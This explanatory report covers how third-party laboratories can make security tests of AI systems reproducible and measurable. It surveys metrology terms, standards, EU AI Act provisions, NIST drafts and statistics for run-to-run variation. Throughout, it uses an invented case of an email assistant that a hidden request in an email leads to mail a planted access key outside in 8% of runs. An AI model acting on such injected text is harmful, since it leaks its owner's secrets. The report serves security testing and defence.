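# Reproducible and Measurable AI Behaviour in Third-Party Security Testing

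## What a third-party tester needs from an AI system

In third-party security testing of AI, laboratories that neither build nor run a system attack it and report how it behaves. A tester might try to make an assistant give up confidential data or take an action that its owner never authorised. The work borrows from software security and from metrology, the science of measurement, but fits neatly into neither because an AI system can respond differently to the same request. A third-party result is therefore useful only if others can obtain it again (reproducibility) and if it assigns a value to something well defined (measurability).

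In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK's AI Security Institute described independent evaluation as a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and judged the science too immature to certify a system as safe. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers automated tests of what models can do but excludes adversarial testing, so it gives a security laboratory vocabulary but no procedure to follow.

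### A disputed leak

Suppose a laboratory tests an assistant that reads and answers a company's email. The laboratory plants an access key, a long random string, among the assistant's files. It then sends the assistant an email containing a hidden request for the key. In 4 runs out of 50, the assistant mails the key to an outside address. The laboratory reports the leak, but the developer sends the assistant the same email ten times, sees no leak and closes the report.

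The developer and the laboratory can get different results without either being careless. If each run leaks with probability 0.08, independently of the others, the developer had a chance of $0.92^{10}$, about 43%, of seeing no leaks in ten runs. The developer may also have tested a newer version, or one with an outgoing-mail filter that the laboratory's copy lacked, or the laboratory may have counted runs in which the assistant only mentioned that a key existed. The two sides can't resolve the dispute until they agree which system they tested, what state it was in, what counts as a leak and how often leaks happen.

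Real faults can also be hard to reproduce. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), a write-up on the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd, describes ordinary use of ChatGPT that returned what looked like a stranger's medical records. A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible". OpenAI later found a real fault that "occurred only in narrow conditions", reopened the report, fixed the fault, gave the report the top severity rating and paid $2,000. This is the researcher's own account, and it contradicts itself on the main point. According to the abstract, OpenAI confirmed that the data belonged to another user, but according to a later passage, OpenAI did not confirm this.

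A second case was never resolved. *Verifying Security Issues in Generative AI APIs* (2026), from hCaptcha, which makes bot-detection tests, describes an error that the company's researchers deliberately triggered in Google's Gemini service. Gemini returned what looked like another user's programming notebook, though the researchers had sent nothing about programming. They searched the web for distinctive strings from the notebook, in case the model was reproducing training data, and found no match. But the notebook imported a software module that doesn't exist and continued after errors that should have stopped it, which suggests a hallucination (plausible text that the model made up). Google could not reproduce the output and concluded that it might be a hallucination. hCaptcha accepts that possibility and notes that the operator could in principle check its logs for the text, while an outsider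 cannot.

The laboratory in the invented example is better off because it planted the key itself. If that long random string turns up in outgoing mail, the laboratory knows the AI system did not hallucinate it.

### Which system, and in what state

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for predicting the next piece of a text. Users and attackers interact with an AI system, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters, settings and serving software. The email leak depends on nearly all of these parts. The model has to act on the hidden text, the tools have to give it access to files and outgoing mail, and any filter has to let the message through. A change to any of these can remove the leak or create one, even when the weights stay the same.

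For this reason the AI Security Institute wanted evaluators to be able to switch a developer's safeguards on and off. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the same model's capabilities can also differ materially between hosting providers, for instance because one stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory.

A product name doesn't identify exactly which system was tested. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026), a study of code changes written by AI, recorded model identifiers, prompts and settings, but still warns that a hosted model and its serving software may change while the identifier stays the same. A tester would like the developer to provide a frozen copy, or at least a version label that changes whenever any part of the system does. Without either, the tester has to rely on records. The International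 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to note the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, every setting and whether safeguards were on, and to keep complete logs.

State is whatever can differ while the system stays the same, including the conversation so far, the stored files and the current date. Some operators insert the date into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 three sets of multiple-choice questions twice a day for seven consecutive days, using the settings that made its output most predictable. The two runs on any one day always produced the same score, but accuracy varied by up to 4% across the week. They also tested nine openly available models, setting the date themselves, and no date gave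 better results across models or question sets. A tester therefore can't pick a best date and can only fix one or record it. The study used exam questions, so whether a leak rate would vary as much is a guess, but a tester who hasn't recorded the date can't rule it out.

### How a language model produces text

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

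$p_i = \dfrac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$

The system then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and passes the longer text back to the model, so a 300-token reply takes 300 draws. Each draw changes the text on which all later probabilities depend, so two runs that first differ at the fifth token may have little in common by the fiftieth.

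The $T$ in the formula is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. If the email assistant reaches a point with only two possible continuations, and at temperature 1 it refuses with probability 0.92 and complies with probability 0.08, the odds of refusal are 11.5 to 1. Changing the temperature raises those odds to the power $1/T$. At temperature 0.5 they become about 132 to 1, and the assistant complies in fewer than one run in a hundred. At temperature 2 they fall to about 3.4 to 1, and it complies in about 23 runs in a hundred. At temperature zero the software by convention always takes the most likely token, so the assistant always refuses and the leak no longer occurs. Real replies contain many such choices, so these figures are only illustrative, but a laboratory testing at temperature 1 and a developer testing at zero could keep reaching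 different conclusions about the same weights.

The draws come from a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the random seed. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software makes the same draws and produces the same text. But the probabilities can shift, and a fixed seed can't correct for that. Output therefore varies even at temperature zero, partly because of how a provider groups requests for processing.

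### Repeatability, reproducibility and three grades of agreement

The third edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) defines repeatability as the closeness of results when the same operators repeat a measurement with the same procedure and equipment, in the same place, within a short time. Reproducibility is the closeness of results when places, operators and measuring systems differ. Both are matters of degree, which metrologists usually express as a standard deviation. Anyone who claims reproducibility should state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

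The vocabulary has a middle category, intermediate precision, for the same procedure repeated in the same place over a longer period. AI testers rarely use the term, though it describes a common situation in which one laboratory runs the same test in March and June on a hosted system that may have changed in between. GPT-5.1's scores matched within a day, which is good repeatability, but drifted over the week, which is a loss of intermediate precision.

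Computing bodies have used the words differently. ACM, the main professional society for computing, awards badges to papers whose results other people have checked. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated". "Reproduced" now means that a different team got the result with the original set-up, and "replicated" means that a different team got it with its own set-up. Badges awarded before the change keep the old meanings. This report follows metrology, where reproducibility covers both situations.

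For AI systems it also matters what is supposed to agree. Three grades are useful:

- Identical output: the rerun produces the same text and the same actions, token for token.
- Identical verdict: the wording may differ, but each test case gets the same recorded outcome, such as "key sent" or "key not sent".
- Same rate: single runs may come out differently, but over many runs the outcome occurs about equally often.

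Identical output guarantees an identical verdict only if the scoring is fixed. A second language model acting as judge may score the same text differently on two occasions. Identical verdicts in every case guarantee the same rate, but two laboratories can get the same rate from different verdicts. For example, each could record 4 leaks in 50 runs with no leaking test case in common. The level of reproducibility required should depend on the purpose of the test. An engineer tracing a fault wants identical output to step through the failure, while rates are enough for a buyer comparing two assistants. Deciding how close two rates must be to count as the same requires statistics.

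*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes results reproducibility, where a fresh implementation gives statistically similar values, from inferential reproducibility, where varied set-ups lead to similar conclusions. If a second laboratory builds its own email test and finds leaks in 3% of runs where the first found 8%, the rate may well have failed to reproduce, but both results support the conclusion that hidden text in an email can extract a key.

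### What the test measures

The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. OIML's vocabulary requires a measurand's specification to describe the state of the thing measured. In its example, if the measurand is a steel rod's length at 20 °C, a reading taken at 23 °C needs a correction. For an AI assistant, a usable measurand would be the probability that it sends a complete secret key to an outside address in a single run on an email drawn from a stated set of attacks. The specification would also state that the test uses this version of the assistant at temperature 1, with the mail filter on and the key in a named folder. "Whether the assistant leaks secrets" is not a measurand because it leaves these details out. A behaviour is measurable in this sense when someone can write such a specification and a test can estimate the measurand's value.

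Extra runs cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete definition of what is being measured. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty, and no measurement can have a total uncertainty below it. If the definition doesn't specify the temperature, 1% and 23% may both be correct values of "the leak rate", and ten thousand runs at one setting won't reveal the ambiguity. The rule for counting successes matters as much. If each attempt has an 8% chance of success, an attacker with ten independent attempts has about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, and a report could honestly give either figure as the attack success rate.

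Unlike a rate, a single verdict such as "leaked" is a class, with no size or unit. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went out for voting in April 2026, adds a chapter on such nominal properties and calls the act of determining one an examination. The minutes of the *28th Meeting* (2026) of JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the vocabulary, record that a November 2025 workshop on AI identified a need for terminology shared by metrology and AI.

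A precise, repeatable number can still mislead if the test lacks validity. Suppose a test checks whether an assistant leaks a secret key. Internal validity is the degree to which the result comes from what the tester thinks it comes from. It fails if the harness, the software that runs the test, copied the key into the outgoing message itself. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures the concept it claims to measure. A key labelled "dummy-key-for-testing" would be a poor test of how an assistant guards secrets, since the assistant might treat the string as worthless. External validity is the degree to which the result holds outside the test. It would suffer if the live assistant sat behind a filter that was absent in the laboratory. Reproducibility doesn't guarantee any of these. For example, a faulty harness can produce the same false leak every time, in every laboratory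 that installs it.

### Whether a finding has to reproduce

Many people who handle security reports require findings to be reproducible. If nobody else can reproduce a finding, they have only the laboratory's word for it. A developer who can't trigger a fault will struggle to locate it and can't tell whether a repair worked, because the test runs were clean before the repair too. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* calls reproducibility key to giving product teams something they can act on, and concedes that probabilistic output makes it harder to achieve. Under the safety bug bounty that OpenAI launched in March 2026, a reported hijack of an AI agent by hostile text "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time", so the leaking email assistant, at 8%, would not qualify.

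Repetition also lets testers rule out false alarms. NCC Group, a security consultancy, advises testers to send the same attack text several times, because it may work only on a later try. Testers should then verify any success, the firm advises, because a model asked for its secret instructions may invent some.

The strongest argument against a strict reproduction rule is that security concerns what can happen. One working attack proves that a weakness exists, however many attempts fail, and an attacker who can easily try again needs only one success. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a personal blog post, argues that a 50% rule applied to a probabilistic system shuts out most real findings. The post gives no count to support "most", but it is hard to dispute that such a rule would exclude some. A strict rule would also have left Uzonyi's report closed. Failed reruns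 are weak evidence of absence even for ordinary bugs. For *AIFaultBench* (2026), researchers spent up to three hours on each of 770 reported faults in AI software, with random seeds fixed, and failed to reproduce 118 of them.

Defenders of the precondition can answer that "it worked once" is also a claim that needs checking, and that the Gemini notebook shows such a claim may never be settled. A planted key and a complete log largely meet that objection, because a second party can use them to check the event without repeating it. But the developer can't learn from them how often the attack works, or whether a leak in one run out of a thousand is as urgent as a leak in one run out of two, a question on which testers and developers still disagree.

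## What standards, law and testing guidance require

No written rule would settle the dispute over the email assistant. The main texts on AI testing call for consistent or reproducible results, but they don't specify how many times to run a test or how closely two laboratories' results must agree. Older standards for laboratories and security products are stricter about repeating tests, but they suit products that don't change between tests. Most of these texts are voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main security requirements will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

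### ISO/IEC 17025 and the retained sample

ISO/IEC 17025 (2017) is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. An AI tester usually needs to follow it only if they want accreditation, which is formal recognition of competence by a national body.

Under the standard, a laboratory must identify each item it tests unambiguously and keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original. It must also evaluate its measurement uncertainty, or estimate it where the method rules out a rigorous calculation. The test report must give the dates of the work and state that the results relate only to the items tested. These requirements are closest to the same-rate grade, because a laboratory that reports a leak rate of 8% has to know how far that figure might move on a rerun. They do not require identical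 output or verdicts.

The laboratory in the email example invented its test, so it would also have to validate the method, which means showing that it suits its purpose. It could email the planted key out by hand to check that the harness detects it. It could then run the test on an assistant with no access to the key to check for false alarms.

The requirement to check that results stay valid over time is harder to meet for AI. The methods listed in the standard include comparing results with other laboratories and retesting retained items. A laboratory that tests concrete can keep a sample, and an AI laboratory can similarly keep downloaded weights and a copy of the serving software. When the assistant is hosted, the laboratory keeps only the logs, which it cannot retest. The standard also leaves the choice of attacks to the laboratory and its client.

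### Common Criteria and the fixed product

The Common Criteria are the main international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls. ISO/IEC 15408 contains the criteria, and ISO/IEC 18045 contains the evaluator's method. Certification is voluntary unless a buyer or regulator requires it.

An evaluation starts by identifying exactly what is being tested. The developer labels the product with a unique reference, and the evaluator checks that the test configuration matches the one in the security target, the document that defines what is under evaluation. The evaluator also checks that the product is correctly installed and in a known state. From the second of the seven assurance levels upwards, the evaluator reruns at least a sample of the developer's tests and adds new ones. The records must cover the set-up, starting conditions, inputs, expected results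 and actual results. Another evaluator should be able to repeat the test and reach the same overall result, which this report calls "identical verdict", although details such as the time in an audit log may differ.

Requiring identification and a known state is sensible for AI too, and a tester with a frozen copy can meet both requirements. Expecting identical verdicts is more of a problem. Suppose the developer and the evaluator each run the malicious email once against the assistant that leaks 8% of the time. The probability that neither run leaks is $0.92^2$, or about 85%. The evaluator would then confirm the developer's result, and both would wrongly conclude that the assistant doesn't leak. The procedure works well for a firewall that consistently blocks a given packet or lets it through, but results from a system that samples its output have to be compared over sets of runs.

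Penetration testing under the Common Criteria comes closer to what AI testers need. The evaluator tries to break the product and rates the effort an attack takes, based on time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment. An 8% success rate can be rated this way, as an average of 12.5 attempts per success. That takes very little effort if each attempt is one email, but much more if the first failure alerts a guard.

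The scheme has the most difficulty with updates because a certificate covers only the evaluated version. After a change, the developer submits an impact analysis, and a major change requires a new evaluation. The operator of a hosted assistant may change its instructions, filters or weights many times a year. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) presented a mathematical proof, based on Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness, to support moving AI security to continuous monitoring and updating. EN 304 223, the baseline AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, stays closer to the product model. Developers who follow it treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. This is a workable compromise, but a small change to a mail filter might not count as major and could still determine whether the key leaks.

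### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act's security requirements apply to providers of high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and those used as safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A company email assistant would normally fall outside both groups.

Article 15, in the European Commission's online text, requires a system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in all three throughout its lifecycle. The system must also resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's defences must address threats such as tampering with training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Hidden instructions in an email fit this general wording,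 though the article doesn't mention them.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article now applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

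Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify a grade of reproducibility. Its requirement that systems perform consistently throughout their lifecycle resembles intermediate precision, which is agreement between measurements made over time. A system whose leak rate rose from 1% to 8% after an update would arguably fail this requirement, but the article sets no limit on the change and no number of attempts for measuring it. It leaves measurement methods to future work, which the Commission must encourage together with metrology and benchmarking bodies.

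Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested the system. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* explains that Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the accuracy metrics. The documentation must also include test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Providers keep this documentation for the authorities, so an independent laboratory has no automatic right to read it.

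The Act also does not guarantee that an independent laboratory is involved. Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. For products under Annex I, the Parliament and Council clarified that a manufacturer need not choose a third-party assessment only because the product contains a high-risk AI component. They also copied a rule into the AI Act from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. Under this rule, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. Whether anyone tests the system with hostile text may then depend on how seriously the manufacturer takes such attacks in its own risk assessment.

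### A ban that depends on reproducibility

The Omnibus also made reproducibility part of a legal prohibition. The AI Act now bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2026 as the ban's start date.

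Some systems can produce such material although they were not built to. Placing one on the market is illegal only if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification.

The Parliament and Council did not specify how often an outcome must recur to count as reproducible. A single output that nobody can obtain again would presumably not qualify. A prompt that works once in twelve attempts is harder to classify, because it would fail the 50% rule in OpenAI's bug bounty, yet any user could get the result within minutes. The recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, support a reading based on rates, because they treat safeguards as adequate if they follow the state of the art and either prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A tester gathering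 evidence would be wise to report the number of attempts as well as the successes. Testers also need legal protection when they work with child sexual abuse material, where the recitals allow for legitimate red-teaming (adversarial testing) to check compliance, but only if national law provides a defence.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. Article 55 covers models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which are the most capable ones. Since August 2025, it has required their developers to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

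Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in its guidance. Requiring all three is valuable because a reproducible result can still be invalid. But the requirement doesn't specify whether texts, verdicts or rates must match, so a developer and an outside evaluator could each claim to have met it by different criteria.

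Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. The signatories' reports to the EU's AI Office include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples help a reader see what the test looked like, but they are too few to reliably show rare failures. If a system leaks in 8% of runs, five random runs will contain no leak about 66% of the time.

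The code is aimed at the model's developer, but another company may build the email assistant on that model and choose the tools, filter and instructions. An evaluation under the code can miss a leak caused by those choices.

### NIST AI 800-2

The closest American counterpart is voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks that software presents and scores. NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists third-party evaluators among the intended readers and gives 31 March as the deadline for comments. AI 800-2 was still a draft when the Network cited it in July.

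The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. It recommends that evaluators document the test settings, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual test items as well as averages. It describes the release of transcripts, the full records of what the system did, as an emerging practice. Its statistical advice distinguishes variation caused by random sampling of the model's output from variation caused by the choice of test items. Together, these practices amount to a standard under which repeated tests should produce the same rate, within a stated uncertainty. A companion NIST document, AI 800-3, proposes statistical models for estimating that uncertainty.

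Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft gives too little weight to repeated runs, treating the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment calls for repetition to be a basic requirement, because an average hides different kinds of failure. For example, two agents might each complete 70 out of 100 tasks on every run. One fails the same 30 tasks each time, so its verdicts are reproducible and its operator can avoid giving it those tasks. The other fails a different 30 on each run, so any task might fail.

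The Princeton researchers base their case on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, and call their findings preliminary. Their argument seems right for security even without those data, because a weakness that one particular email triggers every time needs a different fix from one that any email triggers occasionally. The researchers also want testers to systematically vary the wording of prompts and the test environment. The draft acknowledges that such factors can shift results and that the statistical analysis may not account for them.

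### The Network's best-practice document

The Network's July 2026 guidance builds on AI 800-2 but excludes red-team testing, evaluations of agents (systems that use tools and act in several steps), and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. Many of its practices still apply to agent evaluations. All three exclusions cover the email test, because it attacks the assistant, the assistant uses tools, and the result is a probability of misbehaviour.

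Several practices are still worth borrowing. The Network asks for multiple trials per item and an uncertainty estimate with each result. The natural quantity to estimate is the same rate as in NIST's draft. If a judge model scores the output, evaluators should keep its logs too and compare a sample of its verdicts with human judgements. They should also state how they combine several trials into one score.

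The Network also recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts and settings on one set of test items and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. This advice concerns capability tests, but the same reasoning applies to attacks. If a laboratory rewrites its malicious emails until they work on the assistant being tested, then counts successes on the same emails, the measured success rate will be too high. A second laboratory that draws fresh emails of the same kind will probably find fewer leaks, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

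The document's check for faulty hosting is less convincing for an independent tester. A provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for instance because of a software bug. The document advises evaluators to run a few items first, see whether the scores roughly match the developer's or other published results, and investigate large gaps. This can catch a broken set-up, but it also makes the developer's figures a reference point for the outside test, and a tester might keep adjusting a correct set-up until it agrees with them. Many security behaviours also have no published figure to compare against. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret the results or which practices a laboratory with little money should prioritise.

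### Standards in preparation

Technical standards could eventually supply the missing methods. Once the EU lists a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, to support Article 15 of the Act. ETSI's EN 304 223 already recommends independent security testers, but it sets a baseline of good practice and does not prescribe any attack tests. ISO/IEC has started a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, and in 2025 was preparing a part on red teaming.

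The American texts are voluntary, and several are drafts. In November 2026, NIST issued a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, with particular attention to agents, and asked for comments by 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft gives testers common names for attacks and defences and is meant to inform later guides on assessing security. Laboratories need to agree on these names first, because their success rates aren't comparable if they mean different things by an attack.

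ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which uses the newer label SI for "super intelligence", opens a draft on uplift for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extent to which a system improves people's ability to do a task.

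Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House also completed a framework in August for testing what advanced models can do as attackers. A model could do badly on such a test and still reveal a company's key to anyone who hides the right sentence in an email.

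## Statistics for behaviour that varies from run to run

A laboratory that followed all of this guidance would still have to estimate how much its leak rate might change on a rerun. It can estimate how likely the email assistant is to leak, but not predict whether it will leak on the next run. Individual runs can differ even when the probability of a leak stays the same.

Suppose the laboratory writes many malicious emails instead of one and treats each as a test case. Under stated conditions, case $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of causing a leak in a single run. One email may never work, another may work in 8% of runs, and a third may work almost always. The measurand is the average of $p_i$ over all the emails the laboratory wants to draw a conclusion about, including ones it never wrote.

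The original 4 leaks in 50 runs all came from one email, so they estimate only that email's $p_i$, and only roughly. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%. (A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of experiments.)

### Repeats and new cases

Now the laboratory runs each of $n$ emails $K$ times and averages the results. Chance enters twice, through which emails the laboratory happened to write and through how often each one happened to work. The choice of emails contributes $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$, the variance between cases, which is large when some emails are much stronger than others. A single run of email $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, and averaging $K$ independent runs reduces that to $p_i(1-p_i)/K$. The two contributions add, and averaging over $n$ independently chosen emails divides the total by $n$. The square root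 is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured rate tends to fall from the true one:

$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\dfrac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \dfrac{\mathrm{mean}\,[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nK}}$

A between-case variance of 0.06 and a mean within-case variance of 0.10 are consistent with an assistant that leaks in 20% of runs overall, since the two variances must add up to $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$.

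| Emails | Runs per email | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 |

With 100 emails, no number of repeats gets the error below 2.4 points, because $K$ doesn't appear in the first term. Running 1,000 different emails once each gives half the error of running 100 emails ten times each.

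Repeating runs may help even less in real tests than in the email example, where unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 39%. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. On average, a model's five runs on a problem all passed or all failed about 80% of the time, so results varied little from run to run. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The researchers used a temperature of 0.3 and warn that repeats could matter more at higher temperatures or on problems of medium difficulty.

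Counting 100 emails run ten times each as 1,000 independent tests would give a standard error of 1.3 points, half the correct figure. When Zhou and colleagues pooled their runs this way, their intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

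Repeats still make sense when new cases are expensive. If writing and checking a case costs $c_p$ and one run costs $c_g$, the number of repeats that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is

$K^* = \sqrt{\dfrac{\mathrm{mean}\,[p_i(1-p_i)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)} \cdot \dfrac{c_p}{c_g}}$

In the email example, if a new attack uses as much of the budget as 60 runs, the best choice is ten runs per email. A laboratory needs at least two runs per case to separate the two variances. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, and then spending most of the budget on new problems. That seems sensible for attacks too, although a laboratory that wants to know how reliable its worst email is will have to repeat that email many times.

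### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

The first term under the square root belongs in the error only when the laboratory wants to generalise beyond the cases it tested. A developer checking whether a repair stopped 100 known emails cares only about those emails, so the choice of cases adds no uncertainty. With ten runs of each email, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.10/1000}$, or 1.0 point. A buyer worried about future emails needs to use the full standard error of 2.6 points.

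*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) formally distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that might have been in the set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) had already treated test questions as a sample from an unseen "super-population". Keller and colleagues also insist that evaluators choose one of the two accuracies as their target and state which one they chose.

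They compared the methods on 22 models and three benchmarks, which covered science questions, reasoning puzzles and general knowledge in several languages. The usual error bar divides the standard deviation of the question scores by $\sqrt{n}$. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A test can therefore establish that assistant A leaked less than assistant B on the emails tested without establishing that A is safer against similar emails.

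Keller and colleagues also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the systems and the questions together. In a simple version, system $j$ succeeds on question $i$ with a probability given by

$\log\dfrac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i$

Here $a_j$ is the system's ability and $d_i$ is the question's difficulty, which the model treats as a random draw from a bell curve. For leaks, $a_j$ would be the assistant's susceptibility and $d_i$ how hard it is for email $i$ to succeed. If one email succeeds 8% of the time, an email one unit less difficult succeeds about 19% of the time on the same assistant.

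The mixed models gave scores similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The intervals are narrower because the models make more assumptions, including one about the shape of the difficulty curve. Evaluators should check these assumptions against the data where possible, because a bell curve may fit badly if most emails either always work or never do.

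The models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Tested systems averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning puzzles, one on data in small tables and one on logical fallacies. Results varied more between questions on the table puzzles than on the fallacy puzzles, but were more consistent when a system answered the same question again. The Princeton researchers wanted testers to report this difference.

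A security laboratory has difficulty defining the wider population because attackers write whatever they think will work, whereas exam questions come from a syllabus of sorts. Usually the best a laboratory can do is describe how it produced its emails and claim that the result holds for other emails produced in the same way.

### Variation between laboratories

The same arithmetic applies to a second laboratory. Metrologists write

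$s_R^2 = s_L^2 + s_r^2$

where $s_r^2$ is the repeatability variance and $s_L^2$ is the variance between laboratories. Their sum, $s_R^2$, is the reproducibility variance.

Suppose several laboratories test the same assistant with the same 100 emails, ten runs each. From the earlier figures, the repeatability standard deviation is 1.0 point. If differences between the laboratories' set-ups add variation with a standard deviation of 3 points, the reproducibility standard deviation is $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}$, or about 3.2 points. Two results from the same laboratory should then differ by less than about 3 points in 95% of comparisons. For results from two different laboratories, the limit is about 9 points, and extra runs barely reduce it. If a developer measured 14% and a laboratory measured 20%, the 6-point gap would be within that limit and so wouldn't be evidence that either had made a mistake.

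ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) describes the standard way to estimate these variances, an inter-laboratory experiment. In the basic method, as described in the previous edition (ISO, 2019), each laboratory tests the same material and produces the same number of results. The organisers compute $s_r^2$ from the scatter within laboratories. To get $s_L^2$, they subtract the part due to repeatability from the variance of the laboratories' averages.

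The method is meant for standardised procedures already in regular use in several laboratories, uniform material, and results that roughly follow a bell curve. AI attack tests often meet none of these conditions. A hosted assistant may change between one laboratory's test and the next, and leak rates near zero have a skewed distribution. An experiment with only two laboratories estimates $s_L^2$ from a single difference, which makes the estimate very unreliable.

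Some variation between laboratories comes from choices that look minor. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined a safety test in which three judge models scored 141 replies as acceptable or not, using several wordings of the scoring prompt. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular replies for another 17%. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%.

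A laboratory that always uses one judge never sees this variation. As it adds replies, its interval narrows but the judge's bias stays the same, so the interval becomes more likely to miss the value that a panel of judges would support. In Messing's calculation, using three judges and three prompts halved the standard error at nine times the cost. A larger design with eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error only slightly further.

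These proportions depend on the kind of scoring. Messing found that differences between questions were the largest source of variation on a multiple-choice benchmark, which needs no judge. Scoring the planted key is closer to scoring multiple choice because a program can search outgoing mail for the exact string. Two laboratories that count only complete keys therefore avoid one large source of disagreement.

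### Leaks too rare to see

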